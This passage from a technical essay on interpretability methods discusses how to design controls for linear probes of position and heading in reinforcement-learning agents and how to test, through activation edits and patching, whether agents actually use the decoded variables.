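| Probe on the raw observation | The input already contains position in linear form |
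| Probe on past actions and velocities | The memory is only a record of recent movement |
| Probe on the step number | The agent repeats the same route, so time predicts place |
| Labels shifted in time | Activity and position both drift slowly and correlate by chance |
| A random label for each place | The probe could learn almost any labelling |

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes on the raw observation as a control. Their agent had learned to play Sokoban from reward. In this puzzle, the player pushes boxes onto targets on an 8-by-8 board. For each square, a linear probe predicted whether the agent would step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. Probes on the agent's memory far outperformed probes on the board, so their accuracy cannot be explained by what a linear probe can compute from the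 board alone.

Giving the probe a 3-by-3 patch of squares instead of one considerably improved decoding from raw observations. It hardly improved decoding from the agent's memory, because the memory at each square already contained the information needed for decoding.

A random nonlinear layer can make position easier to decode without any learning, so outperforming a linear probe on raw observations does not show that training helped. Decoding from a trained agent should therefore be more accurate than decoding from either the raw observations or an untrained copy of the agent. In Lange and colleagues' mazes, heading was linearly decodable from the pixels, so even a perfect heading score would not have shown that the agent had learned anything.

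The control for past movement depends on how the agent moves. In a gridworld where every action is a step north, south, east or west, displacement from the start is the sum of all past steps that no wall blocked. A linear probe on the last 20 steps shows how accurately position can be decoded from a record of that length. If a probe on the agent's recurrent state is no more accurate, its score is not evidence of path integration over longer periods. If the agent turns and moves forward instead, its movements have to be rotated by its heading before they can be added up. The researcher can rotate them using the simulator's true headings before giving them to the probe.

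Shifted labels deal with a statistical problem. Activity and position both change slowly, and two unrelated slow signals can correlate strongly by chance. If each value of both signals has a correlation of 0.99 with the value before it, then 10,000 steps provide only about as much evidence as

10,000 × (1 − 0.99²) / (1 + 0.99²) ≈ 100

independent samples. Shuffling the positions step by step makes them change quickly, so it gives too low an estimate of the chance score. It is better to keep the order of the positions and move the whole record by a long interval, or pair the activity with positions from another episode, then refit the probe. Repeating this with many shifts gives a range of chance scores.

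A short shift does not work as a control, because the agent was probably near its current position 20 steps earlier. A long shift can also fail if the agent walks in regular loops, since a shift of exactly one loop lines the positions up again.

### Random labels for words and places

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the representations of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can solve this task only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

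| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the language model. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Words may have been easier to identify from the first layer.

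*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are too unlike natural language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who has the representations, which also reflects how difficult the labels are for the probe to extract. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe reached 74.48% on a control task. This made it the least selective probe in the study by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the other results suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot contain the information needed to predict random labels.

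That assumption fails in a maze, where the equivalent of a word is a place and the real task is to identify the place. If a researcher builds a control for a 50-cell classifier by shuffling the names of the cells, a linear classifier will score the same on the control as on the real task, because the classes are the same under different names, and selectivity will be zero for every network.

Shuffling the coordinates among the cells is a more useful control for regression. If the network has one unit per cell, a linear probe predicts the shuffled coordinates as easily as the real ones, so selectivity is again close to zero, even though the network encodes the agent's cell perfectly. If two units encode the coordinates themselves, the probe fails on the shuffled coordinates and selectivity is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high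 selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. For position, high selectivity is better evidence about the geometry of the code than about whether the network encodes position at all.

Control tasks are more helpful for heading, because a probe may exploit agents' tendency to face certain ways in certain places. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem in language models. Its probes predicted whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning would help a model answer correctly, and earlier states in the chain helped more often. In one control, the researchers shuffled the real labels among states at the same point in the chain. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels, so they had picked up more than the state's place in the chain.

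In a maze, the corresponding control shuffles the headings among visits to the same cell. Suppose an agent walks east through a corridor on 90% of its visits and west on the others. A probe that identifies the corridor and always outputs "east" there is 90% accurate on both the real and the shuffled headings. Only accuracy above that on the shuffled headings is evidence that the activity encodes heading separately from place.

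### Near-copies in the test data

Even careful baselines can mislead if the test data overlap with the fitting data. If a researcher randomly assigns 80% of the steps to fitting, 96% of the test steps have at least one direct neighbour in the fitting data. If the agent moves 10 centimetres per step, a decoder that copied the position of the most similar fitting step would often be off by only 10 centimetres. Berg's single-episode probe got its misleading score this way.

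The Atari researchers made sure that no example appeared in both the fitting and the test data. This prevents exact copies but not near-copies.

| What the researcher sets aside | What the test data still share with the fitting data | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | Almost the same moments | Very little |
| The end of each episode | The same episodes | The probe works later in an episode |
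| Whole episodes | The same places | The probe works on new visits |
| Whole regions | The same environment | The code extends to places missing from the fit |
| Whole environments | Only the agent | One code works across environments |

Luo and colleagues held out locations for testing, but these were scattered among the locations used for fitting, so the test was easier than one that held out a whole region. *World Modeling in Transformers* found that the outcome of a location test can depend on how the model was trained. At held-out intersections, decoding of the current position was more than 99% accurate for models trained on random walks, 50.3% for a model trained on shortest paths, and 33.2% for one trained on noisy versions of shortest paths.

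Bush and colleagues tested their probes on a separate set of Sokoban levels, and Monaci and colleagues used the standard split of their building scans into training and validation scenes. The probes in both studies predicted quantities that have the same meaning in every environment. The meaning of maze coordinates may change from one maze to another, so a probe that fails in a new maze may still have decoded a real code specific to the maze it was trained on.

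### Agents that visit different places

Two agents can have equally precise position codes and very different scores. Suppose the mean squared position error is 1 m² for both. If one agent roams widely, so that its position has a variance of 25 m², then

R² = 1 − 1/25 = 0.96

If the other stays in a smaller area and its position has a variance of 4 m², then

R² = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

Reporting the error in metres removes this difference, but not the effect of where each agent spends its time. Suppose both agents have a typical error of 0.5 metres near a landmark and 2 metres elsewhere. An agent that spends 80% of its time near the landmark has an RMSE of 1.0 metres, while one that spends 20% there has an RMSE of 1.8 metres. Averaging the squared error within each cell first, then across the cells that both agents visited, would give them the same score.

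The problem is worst for the untrained baseline. An untrained agent that chooses its own actions may jitter around its starting point, and its low R² may then reflect the small variance of its position. Differences in range can also affect comparisons between training objectives. Berg's agents ranged farther from the origin with the position-prediction loss than without it. Range alone is unlikely to explain the drop to chance that Simmons-Edler and colleagues saw without this loss, but it might explain a moderate drop in R².

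The most direct solution is to replay the same trajectories through every agent, ignoring the actions each network would choose, as Liu and Borisyuk did in their maze with a shortcut. The Atari study likewise compared all its encoders on screens from the same players.

Replaying another agent's trajectory through a network with memory may put the network in states that it would never reach by itself. A probe may do worse on those states even if the network encodes position well on its own trajectories. Researchers can check for this by also scoring each agent on its own trajectories. If one agent scores highest in both tests, its lead is probably not due to its choice of route or to the unfamiliar trajectories.

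### Linear and nonlinear decoders

The accuracy gap between a linear and a nonlinear decoder can depend on how the researcher designs them. For example, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* probed GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that received a text drawing of the whole grid and chose one move at a time. Each probe received the model's activations z and the coordinates (x, y) of one cell, and predicted whether that cell contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. On 11-by-11 grids, the linear probe reached 39.1% and the nonlinear probe 75.7%. The researchers take this gap as a sign that the model encodes its environment nonlinearly.

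The linear probe could not have drawn most of these grids, however well the model encoded them. Its logit for each type of cell c is

w_c·z + u_c x + v_c y + b_c

For a given z, each logit is a linear function of the cell's coordinates, and the activations can change its intercept but not its slopes. The cells assigned to any one type must therefore form a single convex region. Walls and corridors in a maze are interleaved, so this probe would fail even if the activations contained a separate, perfectly readable number for every cell. The nonlinear probe can combine the activations with the coordinates and does not have this limitation.

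The linear score is also low compared with a trivial baseline. All but two of the 121 cells are wall or open floor, so always guessing the more common type would be right at least 49% of the time, if every cell counts equally. The researchers rebalanced the probes' training data to make each cell type equally common, which encourages probes to predict "agent" and "goal" too often, and the nonlinear probe did mark several cells around the true locations. A fairer linear test would be a separate classifier for each cell, or a regression from the activations to the agent's two coordinates.

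The linear probe was competitive at decoding the distance to the goal, which did not require a cell's coordinates. The table gives results before and after the model wrote out its reasoning.

| Probe | R² before | R² after | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.42 | 0.47 | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| Nonlinear | 0.40 | 0.36 | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

The linear probe had the higher R², but the nonlinear probe had the smaller average error. Since R² depends on squared errors, the nonlinear probe was probably closer most of the time but made more large errors.

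The researchers also used decoders of different sizes to predict the agent's next ten moves. They reasoned that if the decoders were solving the maze themselves, larger ones should do consistently better. A decoder with four layers did not consistently beat one with two. This is only moderate evidence that the decoders weren't solving the maze, because a larger decoder can also do worse by overfitting the 3,000 training examples.

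Running linear and nonlinear decoders on the trained network, an untrained copy and the raw observation would help show whether training added information about position or made existing information easier to decode linearly. Suppose linear decoders score an R² of 0.90 on the trained network and 0.50 on the untrained one, while nonlinear decoders score 0.95 on both. Training then made position easier to decode linearly without adding much information about it. If even a strong nonlinear decoder scores much lower on the untrained network, training probably helped the network retain or accumulate information that random weights would have lost.

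## Testing whether the agent uses what the probe finds

Training may make an agent's position easier to decode even if that information doesn't affect what the agent does. An agent may also rely on position in a form that a linear probe cannot recover. Researchers can test whether the agent uses position by changing the representation and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

### Decoding without use, and use without decoding

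Suppose a representation has two parts, h = (x, u), where x is the agent's position and u is the bearing of a landmark it can see. The policy turns left with probability

P(left) = σ(w u)

where w is a weight and σ converts any number into a probability. A linear probe recovers x with an R² of 1, but the policy gives x no weight. Overwriting x with any other position would leave the action unchanged. In an agent with memory, the update of u would also have to ignore x.

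For the opposite case, take an agent that always faces north or south in a room. Unit a is 1 when it faces north and −1 when it faces south. Unit b is 1 when the nearer side wall is on its right and −1 when that wall is on its left. The agent is in the eastern half of the room whenever a and b are equal, so the product ab is 1 in the eastern half and −1 in the western half. If all four combinations are equally common, ab is uncorrelated with both units, and the best linear probe has an R² of zero. A policy with two hidden units can still compute the product:

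ab = max(0, a + b) + max(0, −a − b) − 1

The agent can then walk west from the eastern half and east from the western half. A linear probe on the two hidden units would identify perfectly which half the agent is in, so the probe's result depends on which layer the researcher probes. A policy with a single linear layer could not use the product this way.

### A teacher and a student that steer alike

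In a less artificial example, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026), in *LCLA*, used PPO to train a teacher network to drive a wheeled robot to objects such as chairs and plants in a simulated room. The teacher had no camera. Its 159 inputs included the goal's coordinates relative to the robot, the sine and cosine of the goal's bearing, the robot's velocity and the locations of obstacles.

The researchers then froze the teacher and trained a student to predict the 256 activations of the teacher's second hidden layer from a camera image and a written instruction. This training was supervised, used no reward, and also penalised differences between the actions that the predicted and true activations produced. When the student drove the robot, the teacher's remaining layers turned the student's predictions into wheel speeds.

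Linear probes on the teacher's activations recovered the goal's relative coordinates and distance with an R² of 1.000, and its bearing to within 0.03 degrees. On the student's activations, the R² for coordinates and distance was near zero. But when the researchers ran both sets of activations through the teacher's remaining layers, the resulting steering directions, left or right, matched in 84.3% of held-out states. The student reached its goal in 90.4% of episodes in the training room, compared with 97.7% for the teacher.

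The teacher's perfect scores are unsurprising because the decoded quantities were among its inputs or followed directly from them. These quantities also describe where the goal is relative to the robot, not where the robot is in the room. The student's result is more informative because it shows that a controller can steer well even when the goal's coordinates are not linearly decodable from its activations.

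However, the two matched only loosely. Their wheel speeds correlated at only 0.56 and 0.60, and two unrelated policies that each steered left 91% of the time would also agree in 84% of states. Subedi and colleagues give no bearing error for the student, although bearing matters more for steering than distance does. A linear probe on the next layer, which is closer to the wheel speeds, might have decoded the goal's direction.

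### Equal decoding and unequal planning

Singh's two-room experiments reproduced LeWorldModel, a world model trained without any reward for reaching a goal, so it is not a reinforcement-learning agent. A separate planner tries out many action sequences in the model and picks one whose predicted result is close to the features of the goal image.

Singh trained one version from the released configuration files and another after correcting four data-processing details that the files omitted. Linear probes recovered position almost equally well from both, with an R² of 0.9977 for the first and 0.9971 for the second, but the corrected version's prediction loss on held-out data was 36 times lower.

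The planning tests compared the corrected version with the original developers' model and with another of Singh's uncorrected versions. The table gives the share of 50 goals that each model reached. Prediction error is relative to the error from predicting that nothing moves.

| Model | Prediction error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames ahead, 50 steps | Goal 100 frames ahead, 150 steps |
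|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, uncorrected | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Developers' | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's, corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |

Singh reports an R² of about 0.99 for every configuration, although the probe score of 0.9977 came from a different model than the uncorrected one in the table. The developers reported a correlation of 0.996 for their model. Position decoding therefore cannot explain why success ranged from 12% to 54% on the same distant goals. Prediction accuracy does not explain it either, since the model with the least accurate predictions succeeded most often. That model also received one frame at a time instead of three, so Singh could not isolate the cause.

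The choice of goal had an even larger effect. The developers' model reached 84% of goals when the goal was the agent's recorded position 25 frames later. It reached 8% when the goal was the target the data-collecting agent had been heading for, even with three times as many steps.

In an earlier phase, Singh tested planning in a simplified copy of the arena that looked almost the same to a person. Planning there performed worse than random actions, while the position probe scored 0.99 throughout. The probe's test images came from the real arena, so its score did not reflect the encoder's failure on images from the copy.

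The planner probably depended heavily on position and failed for other reasons, since it compared image features from which position could be decoded almost perfectly. Poor navigation is therefore weak evidence that a decodable variable is unused.

### Removing a heading and writing in another

Let W be the matrix of a sine-cosine probe, with one row of weights for the cosine and one for the sine. For simplicity, assume that the researcher has subtracted the mean from each activation and that the probe has no intercept. The pseudo-inverse of W is

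W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

which exists in this form as long as neither row is a multiple of the other. To remove the decoded heading, the researcher projects the representation onto the directions that the probe ignores:

h′ = h − W⁺Wh

The probe's output is then Wh′ = Wh − WW⁺Wh = 0, because WW⁺ is the identity matrix. The researcher runs the agent with h′ in place of h at every step and checks whether it navigates worse.

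Writing in a new heading gives a more specific test:

1. Pause the agent and compute the probe's output, Wh.
2. Choose a new heading θ′ and set y′ = (cos θ′, sin θ′).
3. Replace h with h′ = h + W⁺(y′ − Wh).
4. Let the agent continue, and compare its next turn with the turn it would have made from h.

The edit works as intended on the probe, since

Wh′ = Wh + WW⁺(y′ − Wh) = y′

It is also the smallest change to h that produces this output. If the probe has an intercept b, Wh becomes Wh + b in the formula.

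The edited heading determines the expected turn. If the goal is due north and the agent faces east, changing the encoded heading to north should make the agent go straight ahead instead of turning left, and changing it to west should make the agent turn right. A researcher can try many headings and plot the change in turning against the change in bearing. An edit that merely disrupts the network would be unlikely to produce the expected turn for each heading.

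Two controls help interpret the result. The first makes random edits of the same size to measure how much any such disturbance changes the turn. The second replaces the whole representation with one recorded at the same place when the agent was actually facing the new direction, to test whether this layer can influence the turn at all.

The length of y′ also matters. If ridge regression has shrunk the probe's typical output to a length of 0.5, setting y′ to a vector of length 1 exaggerates the signal. Rotating the decoded vector to the new heading without changing its length avoids this.

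*World Modeling in Transformers* reports a similar edit for position, in a network trained on taxi routes rather than by reinforcement learning. The researchers chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the same destination but required different moves to reach it. When the taxi was at the first intersection, they subtracted the direction representing that intersection from the network's activations and added the direction representing the second. In up to 93% of 200 scenes, depending on the strength of the edit, the network's next move was the one that would reach the destination from the second intersection. The success rate was 76.5% when they subtracted the first direction once and added the second once, and 49% when they subtracted three times as much as they added.

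### Moving the goal inside a maze-solving network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, edited an agent's internal representation of where its goal was. The agent, trained by reinforcement learning, was a mouse that had to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. Its network had no memory but saw the whole maze from above. During training the cheese was always near the top-right corner, and in later tests the agent sometimes went to that corner and ignored cheese elsewhere.

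About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or channels, of 16 by 16 numbers. The researchers looked at pictures of the channels and found 11 with high activations at the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with those recorded in another maze, and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed at the point where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. Across 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

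The 11% is a useful control because it measures the effect of everything else the channels carry. Two cheese locations often call for the same first move, and the agent sometimes ignores cheese anyway, so the remaining 60% is not a failure rate.

In another experiment, the researchers set one of that layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured how well this worked with the geometric mean of the probabilities that the agent assigned to each correct move along the path. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average over all target squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also have carried its location.

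These interventions are good evidence that the agent used a code for the goal's location, just as replacing the goal code was for Banino and colleagues' agent. The maze study did not edit any code for the agent's own position.

### Rerouting a Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues used their probes' weights to change the plans of their Sokoban agent. The memory in each of the agent's three layers contains 32 numbers for every square of the board. Besides the probes for the agent's own steps, the researchers had fitted probes that used these numbers to predict whether the agent would next push a box off a given square, and in which direction.

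The researchers built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long route. At squares on the short route, they added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the agent's memory. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the required direction. An intervention succeeded only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested the agent's own route in 200 levels and the route of a box in another 200. The table compares the trained probes' vectors with random vectors of similar length.

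| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the agent's route varied so much with random vectors that at least one of the five random sets in the third layer must have worked in most levels. A single random control could therefore have been badly misleading. The trained vectors were consistently better, and the agent still solved the puzzle, so damage to the network is a poor explanation for the trained vectors' effect.

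Adding a weight vector w_k is less precise than using the pseudo-inverse formula. It raises the probe's score for class k by ‖w_k‖² without setting it to a chosen value, and it can also change the scores of the other classes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban agent with a similar design, whose plan the researchers could read directly from individual channels without a probe.

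In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with a GRU by evolution strategies, which use reward but no gradients. The agent moved through mazes of 10 by 10 squares and saw only the 3-by-3 squares around it. In a new maze, it typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. It needed only about 50 when the researchers gave it a memory recorded after it had settled on the best route.

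They then looked for the weighted sums of memory that correlated most strongly with maps of the agent's routes. They converted the recorded memory into these sums, randomised some of them, and converted the result back with a pseudo-inverse. The agent still needed about 50 steps when they kept only the sums most closely related to routes and randomised the rest. When they randomised only the route-related sums, it needed about 250. That is no worse than starting with an empty memory, so the edit apparently removed knowledge of the route without otherwise impairing the agent. However, the sums describe whole routes and may not encode the agent's current position.

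### A decodable rotation with almost no effect

The best direct test of a heading-like variable comes from robots that follow people. In *Knocked Off Course*, Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) studied three vision-language-action models, which turn video and a written description into movements. A simulated bump turned the robot so far that the person it was following could leave its view, and the robot had to turn back to recover.

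A linear probe could decode from the models' activations whether the robot had been turned left or right. A simple scripted controller found the person again more often when given the true direction than when given a guessed direction, for all three models and in all three sets of buildings. But after a sudden bump, the models themselves turned back only slightly more often than expected by chance.

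To find out whether the decoded direction affected the turn, the researchers produced a mirrored version of each event, in which the bump turned the robot the other way and all earlier images were identical. They copied parts of the activity from the mirrored run into the original one. If D_e is the full effect of mirroring on the turn in event e, and Δ_e is the effect of copying one part, the share that this part carries is

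M = Σ_e sign(D_e) Δ_e / Σ_e |D_e|

Copying the whole state from which the model chose its action reproduced 73% to 100% of the effect, so editing that state could change the turn. Copying only the direction found by the probe reproduced less than 3% at every layer. Removing that direction changed the share of corrective turns by at most one percentage point. The turn mostly followed the person's location in the image, which mirroring also changed.

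The researchers then retrained one model on a small amount of additional data. Before choosing an action, some versions had to state in words how the robot had moved. Swapping "left" and "right" in these statements reversed the first turn in 68% to 84% of events after a sudden bump. The direction found by the probe still carried less than 1% of the effect. The retrained models used the robot's motion, but through a path that an edit along the probe's direction did not reach. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore say their tests do not rule out nonlinear or distributed use.

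### Redundant copies

An edit can fail because the network has another copy of the variable. Suppose the representation is

h = (cos θ, sin θ, cos θ, sin θ)

and the policy reads only the last two units. A probe that happens to use the first two decodes heading perfectly. If the agent faces east, h is (1, 0, 1, 0), and writing in north gives (0, 1, 1, 0). The policy still receives east, so the turn does not change, although the agent uses heading.

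If a representation contains two identical copies of heading, ridge regression gives them equal weights, so an edit based on the probe changes both. The edit may not change both if one copy is noisier, and a probe on one layer cannot detect a copy in another. Removing the decoded heading can also miss a copy, so a researcher should then fit a new probe to check whether heading is still decodable.

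A better removal uses the covariances between the activations and the heading. Let C be the matrix whose two columns contain each unit's covariance with cos θ and with sin θ. The edit

h′ = h − CC⁺h

makes all of these covariances zero, so no linear probe can outperform a constant guess on the same data. In the four-unit example, it removes both copies. It does not remove nonlinear codes such as cos 2θ, which a nonlinear policy might use.

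Redundancy might explain a negative result in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The researchers moved the agent or the goal in a text drawing of a grid, then copied the model's activations from the altered version into the original, one layer at a time. They used only cases where the two versions called for different actions and the model chose correctly in both. Copying did not change the action in any of the 456 runs.

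The action did not change in any of 144 control runs where it should have stayed the same. A patch that has no effect would also pass this control. The experiment lacks a positive control, such as copying enough layers and words at once to change the action. The unaltered drawing was still available to the rest of the network, so the model may have recovered the original location from it.

### Correlated variables

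Removing a variable can also remove other information. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (2022) describes an agent trained to reach a given point. When the researchers disabled the 50 units most useful for predicting the agent's distance from its starting point, its success rate fell almost to zero. Disabling 50 random units had little effect. These results suggest that the agent relied on its distance from the start, but the 50 units may also have carried other information it needed.

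But six of the 50 units were also among the best for predicting the distance to the target, and disabling only those six also caused a drastic drop. The researchers attribute the original result to the loss of information about target distance. Units that encoded which nearby places the agent could reach were also highly decodable, but disabling them had little effect.

The remedy is to edit one variable and hold the others fixed. Let V be the matrix of a second probe, for example for position and distance to the goal. Stacking W on top of V gives a larger matrix U, and the edit becomes

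h′ = h + U⁺(u′ − Uh)

where u′ contains the new sine and cosine followed by the current output of the second probe, Vh. The decoded heading then changes while the decoded position and goal distance stay the same. This works if the rows of U are linearly independent. It protects only variables that the researcher thought to include, and only in the form that their linear probes capture.

Recording the agent facing many directions in each place also helps. Otherwise the heading probe may partly rely on place, and editing the heading would then change the encoded place too.

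### States that the agent never produces

An edited representation may combine values that never occur together in normal operation. Later layers may respond to it unpredictably, and a change in behaviour is then weak evidence of how the agent normally works. This concern applies to the single activation of 5.5 in the maze-solving network, because Mini and colleagues tuned its size by hand to redirect the agent. It applies less to their other experiment, which replaced whole channels with recorded activations.

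The smallest edit is not necessarily the most natural one. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, and is invertible, the edit

h′ = h + ΣWᵀ(WΣWᵀ)⁻¹(y′ − Wh)

also gives the probe the output y′. It does so with the smallest change relative to the usual variation in the activity, so it favours directions in which the activations normally vary. It can also reach redundant copies. In the four-unit example, a probe on the first two units would now change all four, because the copies vary together.

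The drawback is that this also changes everything else correlated with heading. Replacing W with the stacked matrix U in this formula holds the chosen variables fixed. A researcher can then measure the distance from h′ to the nearest recorded state and compare it with the usual distance between recorded states from different episodes.

Adding random noise to a network's activations shows how much disturbance the network can tolerate. Subedi and colleagues did this to the teacher as it drove. Its success rate was 100% when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, 88% at 2 and 75.5% at 3. If random edits of the same size as a heading edit leave navigation intact, a failure after the heading edit is unlikely to result merely from disturbing the activations.

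### Edits that memory has to carry forward

In a recurrent agent, one edit can affect many later steps, or the next update can erase it. *Compact but Moving* (2026), which studies recurrent world models, points out that an immediate change in output does not show that the network can keep predicting the altered future. It builds on an earlier experiment by Liu and Chen in which a single edit to four dimensions of the memory redirected the next 12 steps of a simulation of two moving objects.

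None of the reinforcement-learning experiments above rewrote an agent's estimate of its own heading. A blind agent that had to track its own movements would be well suited to this test, because it couldn't use images to correct the edited estimate. The second agent in Wijmans and colleagues' memory transplant is close to this kind of agent in the version without position and heading inputs.

Path integration makes a precise prediction for such an agent. If an edit rotates the encoded heading by δ, each later forward movement is added to the encoded position in the wrong direction. The decoded path after the edit should therefore be a copy of the true path, rotated by δ. After the agent walks a distance s in a straight line, the decoded position should be off by

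2s sin(δ/2)

Suppose the heading code is rotated by 90 degrees and the agent then walks 5 metres in a straight line. If the memory uses the edited code to update position, the decoded position should end up 7.1 metres from the true one. If the decoded path stays correct, the memory update either does not use the edited code or has another copy of the heading. If the decoded path rotates but the agent still heads for the goal, the memory uses heading to update position, but the policy steers by other information.
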